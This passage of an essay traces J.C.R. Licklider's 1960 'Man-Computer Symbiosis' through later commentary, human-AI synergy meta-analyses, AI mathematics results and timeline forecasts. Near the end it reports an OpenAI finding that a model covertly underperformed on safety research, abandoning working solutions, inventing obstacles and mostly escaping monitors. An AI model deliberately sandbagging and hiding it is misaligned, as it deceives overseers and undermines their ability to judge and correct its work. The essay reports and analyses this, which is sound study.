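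The word "colleague" supports part of this reading, because Licklider wanted more than a tool, but colleagues are not always equals. In the 1960 text, people make the "approximate and fallible, but leading, contributions", and the computer is secondary in diagnosis and pattern-matching. Licklider came closest to equality in an example where a person and a computer both recall useful precedents for a decision, and the computer then suggests a course of action that agrees with the person's intuition. He expected machines to dominate in the distant future. Tong reports the division of labour but not this prediction.

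Tong also describes Licklider as the ancestor of AI "teammates" and Engelbart as the ancestor of AI "tools", and calls the difference the field's original schism. In this account, Engelbart's heir is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wants designers to build "supertools" and stop talking about teammates. The contrast helps sort present-day designs, but it exaggerates the disagreement in the 1960s. Engelbart cited Licklider's paper with approval, and Licklider's office funded Engelbart's laboratory.

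Tong's best case for Licklider's continuing relevance is a study that used Centaur, an AI model trained to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. The researchers had their own theory of how people choose between options with several features. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and their theory did not, and revised the theory to account for them. Tong reports that the revised theory predicted choices as well as Centaur did and that people could still interpret it. The study closely matches Licklider's first aim, which was for computers to help people formulate problems. It also meets Victor's test, because the researchers ended up with a better theory of their own.

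Other papers discuss Licklider in a sentence or a paragraph. Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, writes that Licklider expected future intelligent systems to come from partnership "rather than autonomous machine intelligence alone". Licklider expected this only for an interim period, and Davis's summary of the paper does not mention that limit.

*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) traces the promise of human-AI synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, to Licklider's vision of computers that would "augment human intellect". The phrase echoes the title of Engelbart's report. In his summary, Licklider promised only that the partnership would do much better "than man alone", which is an easier standard to meet than synergy. Elsewhere he also hoped that the partnership would process data in ways that no existing machine approached, but the machines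 of 1960 could not do most of the work by themselves.

Some writers cite Licklider mainly as a forerunner. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of "symbiotic AI systems", lists the 1960 paper first in its references. Bach's popular magazine article *The Missing Half of the AI Revolution* (2026) opens with Licklider as someone who saw the future of computing "not in machines that replace human intelligence", though Licklider held that view only about an interim period.

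### AI companies and their researchers

Some people at AI companies have made similar arguments without naming Licklider. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a May 2026 post that the company wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Tadepalli (2026) quotes the post skeptically in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, arguing that companies prefer such language to admitting that they plan to automate almost all work. Altman presents augmentation and replacement as alternatives, whereas Licklider expected replacement to follow an interim period of augmentation.

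*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a mission statement from the AI company Thinking Machines, is closer to Licklider in its details. It complains that people must communicate with AI through "a small text box and a long wait", much as Licklider complained about typewriters and batch processing. It cites Friedrich Hayek, Hannah Arendt and John von Neumann, but not Licklider.

Thinking Machines also drops Licklider's idea that the partnership is an interim stage. The company accepts that AI can work alone in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and no relevant knowledge is hidden. But it argues that most work depends on local knowledge that people such as chefs and shopkeepers keep renewing through practice, so machines will continue to need people. This argument would weaken if AI learned to gather such knowledge itself. The company also makes a separate claim about values, that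 what machines should think about "must remain with us". Licklider made no such commitment beyond the early years.

The proposal most like Licklider's is *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, by two researchers at Meta, Weston and Foerster (2025). They expect AI to surpass people at every task in the long run, by a large margin, but see "still time left" before then. They want to use that time to build AI that does research with people instead of AI that improves itself alone, and they expect this "symbiosis" to be both faster and safer. Their main text does not name Licklider, but it shares his idea of a period of partnership before machines surpass people.

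Weston and Foerster depart from Licklider in two ways. They want people and AI to define the goals of research jointly, which is closer to an equal partnership than anything in the 1960 paper. They also want people to remain "always a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of every kind of decision-making, even though they expect machines to surpass people at everything. They explain why people should want that role, but not why people would still be necessary once machines are much more capable.

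## Was the idea too optimistic?

Weston and Foerster's hope that people will always be necessary goes beyond anything in "Man-Computer Symbiosis", but readers have found the 1960 paper too hopeful as well. Inkstain's *Licklider, Through a Glass, Darkly*, a blog post written more than four decades later, praised Licklider's foresight but called his naivety "embarrassing". He could have been wrong about how soon the partnership would come, how well it would perform, who would do what in it, or whether the two sides would work in harmony, and the record differs for each.

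### The schedule

Licklider allowed about five years, until 1965, to build the partnership. By then IPTO was paying for time-sharing systems, but Engelbart didn't show his On-Line System to the public until December 1968. A few laboratories had something like symbiosis within a decade of the paper, but most people waited much longer to use a computer at all.

In his notes *Licklider 1960* (2023), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the paper's forecasts with what happened. He thought Licklider was right that computers would augment people for a long time before replacing them, and he likened the "thinking centers" to cloud computing. He was most critical of the forecast for speech recognition. Licklider had suggested it would take five years, but Karpathy put the figure at 62, counting up to the release of the speech recogniser Whisper.

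Karpathy's comparison is a little unfair, because he was timing a harder task. Licklider's five-year estimate was for recognising about 2,000 words of clear dictation, whereas Karpathy asked when recognition became good enough for casual use. But nobody had managed even the easier task by 1965. The estimate had also shrunk quickly, since large vocabularies had seemed 10 or 15 years away only two or three years before the paper. Then researchers began to hope that computers would speed up the study of speech, and that clever programs might recognise words without much knowledge of how speech works. Licklider noted that this optimism existed only "in some quarters".

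Licklider offered an explanation for this kind of mistake in his 1988 Computer History Museum interview with Pelkey. He said he hadn't known in the 1960s how much faster people can develop a vision than build the hardware and software for it. Six or eight people, he said, could dream up an imposing system in an evening or a couple of days. He and Engelbart had once chaired a group at MIT on systems that would let people communicate directly. The group spent the meeting "having ideas and being happy" and came up with things that would have taken five years to build.

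Licklider had also experienced the delays himself. When he returned to MIT he hoped to push hard on the ARPANET, but the time-sharing system Multics was so late that finishing it became his main task. At IBM he watched an ambitious time-sharing system run into trouble while a rival about a tenth of its size sold 50 or 100 copies. He concluded that the least ambitious project often wins because it is the only one anybody finishes, and said the same had been true of speech understanding. He was talking about networks and time-sharing, not the 1960 paper, but the explanation fits the paper's five-year estimates well.

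Some of the paper's forecasts were too pessimistic. Licklider wrote that "we shall not store all the technical and scientific papers in computer memory", but Karpathy notes that today's language models need trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of digitised text. Licklider also thought a company president would take up symbiosis only "as an avocation", and that specialists would operate the computers in business offices. Karpathy thinks the paper's military emphasis was also a wrong prediction, since businesses and consumers now do most of the computing.

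The worst prediction was the Air Force group's estimate that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. Karpathy wrote in December 2023 that the estimate "evokes a snicker", and he wasn't sure that machines could do so even then. He considered the programs that impressed Licklider a dead end. Their designers wrote knowledge down by hand as logical rules, while the approach that later succeeded needed computing power and data that nobody had in 1960.

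Licklider allowed for error in the paper, saying that the 15 years of partnership "may be 10 or 500". If the partnership began in about 1965, it has lasted some 60 years, which is well within his range. He deserves little credit for that, because the range covers almost any outcome. But the error about 1980 doesn't weaken his proposal, because he argued that the partnership would last long enough to be worth preparing for, and slow progress in AI made it last longer.

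### Better than a person, or better than either?

Licklider promised only that the partnership would beat a person alone, whereas human-AI synergy means beating the AI too.

In a hypothetical case, a person answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, an AI answers 85, and the two together answer 80. Licklider's promise holds, since the person gains 10 correct answers. But there is no synergy, because the AI would have done better alone. This can easily happen when the person makes the final decision on each answer. If the person corrects 4 of the AI's mistakes but overrules 9 of its right answers, the score is 85 + 4 − 9 = 80.

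Real experiments have produced similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The people scored 55 per cent alone, the AI scored 73, and together they scored 69. When the researchers who ran that study used photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone, the AI scored 73, and together they scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

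Vaccaro and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They searched through 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

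| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, finding 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, an average participant with AI did better than about 70 per cent of those without it. The pairs again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35),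 though only 171 of the effect sizes allowed that comparison.

Licklider's modest claim therefore looks right on average, but the stronger claim that later writers have attributed to him looks wrong. The negative results mostly come from tasks that AI does better than people. The interim he described may already be over for those tasks, and there will be more of them as AI improves.

However, the experiments do not closely test what Licklider proposed. He wanted a division of labour, with the computer doing the preparation and the person doing the judging. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 study, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance. They showed a small gain (*g* = 0.22), but with so few results it could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, experiments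 with some division of labour had better results on both measures. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

The 2024 study also left out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone. Licklider thought some problems could not even be formulated without a computer's help, so the study does not cover the kind of problem where he expected the partnership to matter most.

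*Addressing the Synergy Gap* treats the shortfall as a design problem. It argues that researchers concentrate on explanations and interfaces and pay too little attention to matters such as who has authority over a decision and how people make one. Better design could help where the person and the AI each have information the other lacks, but it would help less where the AI is better at the whole task.

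### Who does the thinking?

Licklider expected computers to take over the clerical work of research, even though it involved varied material and steps that kept changing. Inkstain called this "an impossible goal" and observed that people had instead learned to adapt their work to rigid software. That was a reasonable verdict in the early 2000s, but it no longer holds. Licklider had spent hours putting six studies into comparable form, and the AI agents behind *AutoAnalysis* did much the same job for 420 papers, though they may have made mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

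Licklider's example of machine reasoning was high school geometry. Two results from December 2026 show how far machines have come since.

One concerns the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation keeps the points of at least one line on that line. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must similarly map some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space. An internal model at Anthropic proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

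People did little of the mathematics. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) says that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Three separate programs accepted the formal version of the proof.

The other result is a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups, which are objects in number theory. Google DeepMind published its agents' proof that the average size of the "5-torsion" part of certain class groups approaches 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the agents made both the initial discovery and the later advances but worked under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

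Pagano's part is closer to the one Licklider gave to people, who were to guide "the general line of thought". Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Se ha demostrado la hipótesis de Riemann?* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a four-page note in November 2026 announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with the company's model Claude. But Licklider also expected people to form the hypotheses and think up the models. In the invariant subspace case, people posed the question decades earlier, and both people and software judged the answer.

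Some of that judging is still hard to hand over to machines. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted settled. Go Check Yourself therefore examined whether Anthropic's formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces, so a proof about those would have been much less interesting. People also still decide which problems are worth solving. Mathematics may be an unusually easy field for machines to work in alone, since its results are easy to check and, as Thinking Machines argues, its goals are fixed.

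Forecasters disagree about how much longer the interim will last. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

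Counting from 1965, the interim would last about 65 years by Patel's date and about 75 by Erdil's. But the two dates are for different events, and neither forecast covers who would set the goals afterwards. Licklider said people would set them "at least in the early years", so he left room for the change now under way in mathematics.

### Would the partners get along?

Licklider compared people and computers to the fig tree and the wasp, which both gain from living together. He assumed without argument that people and computers would both gain too. He didn't consider a computer whose aims differ from its user's, or a user who comes to depend on the computer in the harmful way Victor later feared.

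Caroline Stockman addresses some of these risks in *Generative AI and the Ethical Risks Associated with Human-Computer Symbiosis*, an article in the *Weizenbaum Journal*. She compares the ideas of Licklider, Engelbart and the mathematician Norbert Wiener with Microsoft's marketing for its AI assistant Copilot. She finds that Copilot largely offers the time savings Licklider wanted, and then discusses three areas of risk.

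Stockman's first concern is responsibility. A Microsoft training module suggested using Copilot to write a job description, draft the interview questions, analyse the applicants' résumés and recommend candidates. A person still formally makes the decision, but by then the software has shaped everything the person sees. Stockman draws on Wiener, who warned in 1964 against passing responsibility to a device that people can't fully understand but presume to be objective.

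She also worries that people may accept false or biased output because it sounds plausible. Copilot can draw on a user's own files, so it may repeat the user's biases in a way that makes them seem objective. Licklider had noticed that human and computer contributions might become hard to separate, but he treated this as a difficulty for analysis, not a danger.

The remaining risk is that people come to count for less, either as replaceable parts of a system or as sources of data. Stockman asks what the machine gets out of the partnership and answers that users' prompts can help to train it. In Licklider's example of the fig tree and the wasp, both partners benefit, but here the machine's share goes to the company that owns it. Stockman notes that Microsoft says it doesn't use business and education accounts for training.

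Stockman's article is better at identifying risks than at showing how common they are, because she studied marketing material and not people at work. She also makes Licklider sound more cautious than he was. She writes that he warned of ethical tensions, but the 1960 paper contains no such warnings, and most of the warnings in her article come from Wiener. Her conclusion that people must keep a central role "at all times" is also her own.

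An OpenAI finding illustrates the problem of a partner with other aims. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, and about 10 per cent when it was presented as safety research. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap.

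The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. But the model didn't refuse openly, and the company's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Applying this to Licklider is an inference. He made people the judges of the computer's contributions, which works only if they can tell whether it tried and failed or deliberately underperformed. A person who relies on the computer for the preparatory work has few ways to tell. The computers of 1960 could break down or contain errors, but they could not deliberately underperform and hide it.

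The partnership also has to make sense to whoever pays for it. *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision*, a 2013 post on the blog Macroresilience, argues that it often doesn't. The post starts from Alan Kay's remark that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and most people don't want to learn the violin. This explains the mass market's lack of interest, but professionals might be expected to put in the practice. According to the post, employers care about how well the whole system performs, not how skilled the person in it is. They can often improve the system by making the machine smarter and the job simpler, and less skilled workers are cheaper and easier to replace. The blogger had seen banks do this with derivatives trading, by building as much of the traders' knowledge as possible into software.

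The argument is mainly about Engelbart, but it also bears on Licklider's division of labour. He relied on people to handle the rare situations the computer had no routine for. Macroresilience points out that someone who mostly just watches a machine never gets the practice to do this, and so is least prepared when the machine fails. The blog credits Licklider with foreseeing a long interim. It also treats his account of "semi-automatic" systems as a description of the AI programme that won, although he was describing something he wanted to avoid.

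A reader named Brett replied in the comments that engineers could add backups instead of relying on skilled people. For example, a self-driving car with a fault could switch on its hazard lights and stop. The blogger answered that backups succeed only if the failures that still get through don't become worse, and that hidden errors in aircraft, nuclear plants and finance can build up into a catastrophe.
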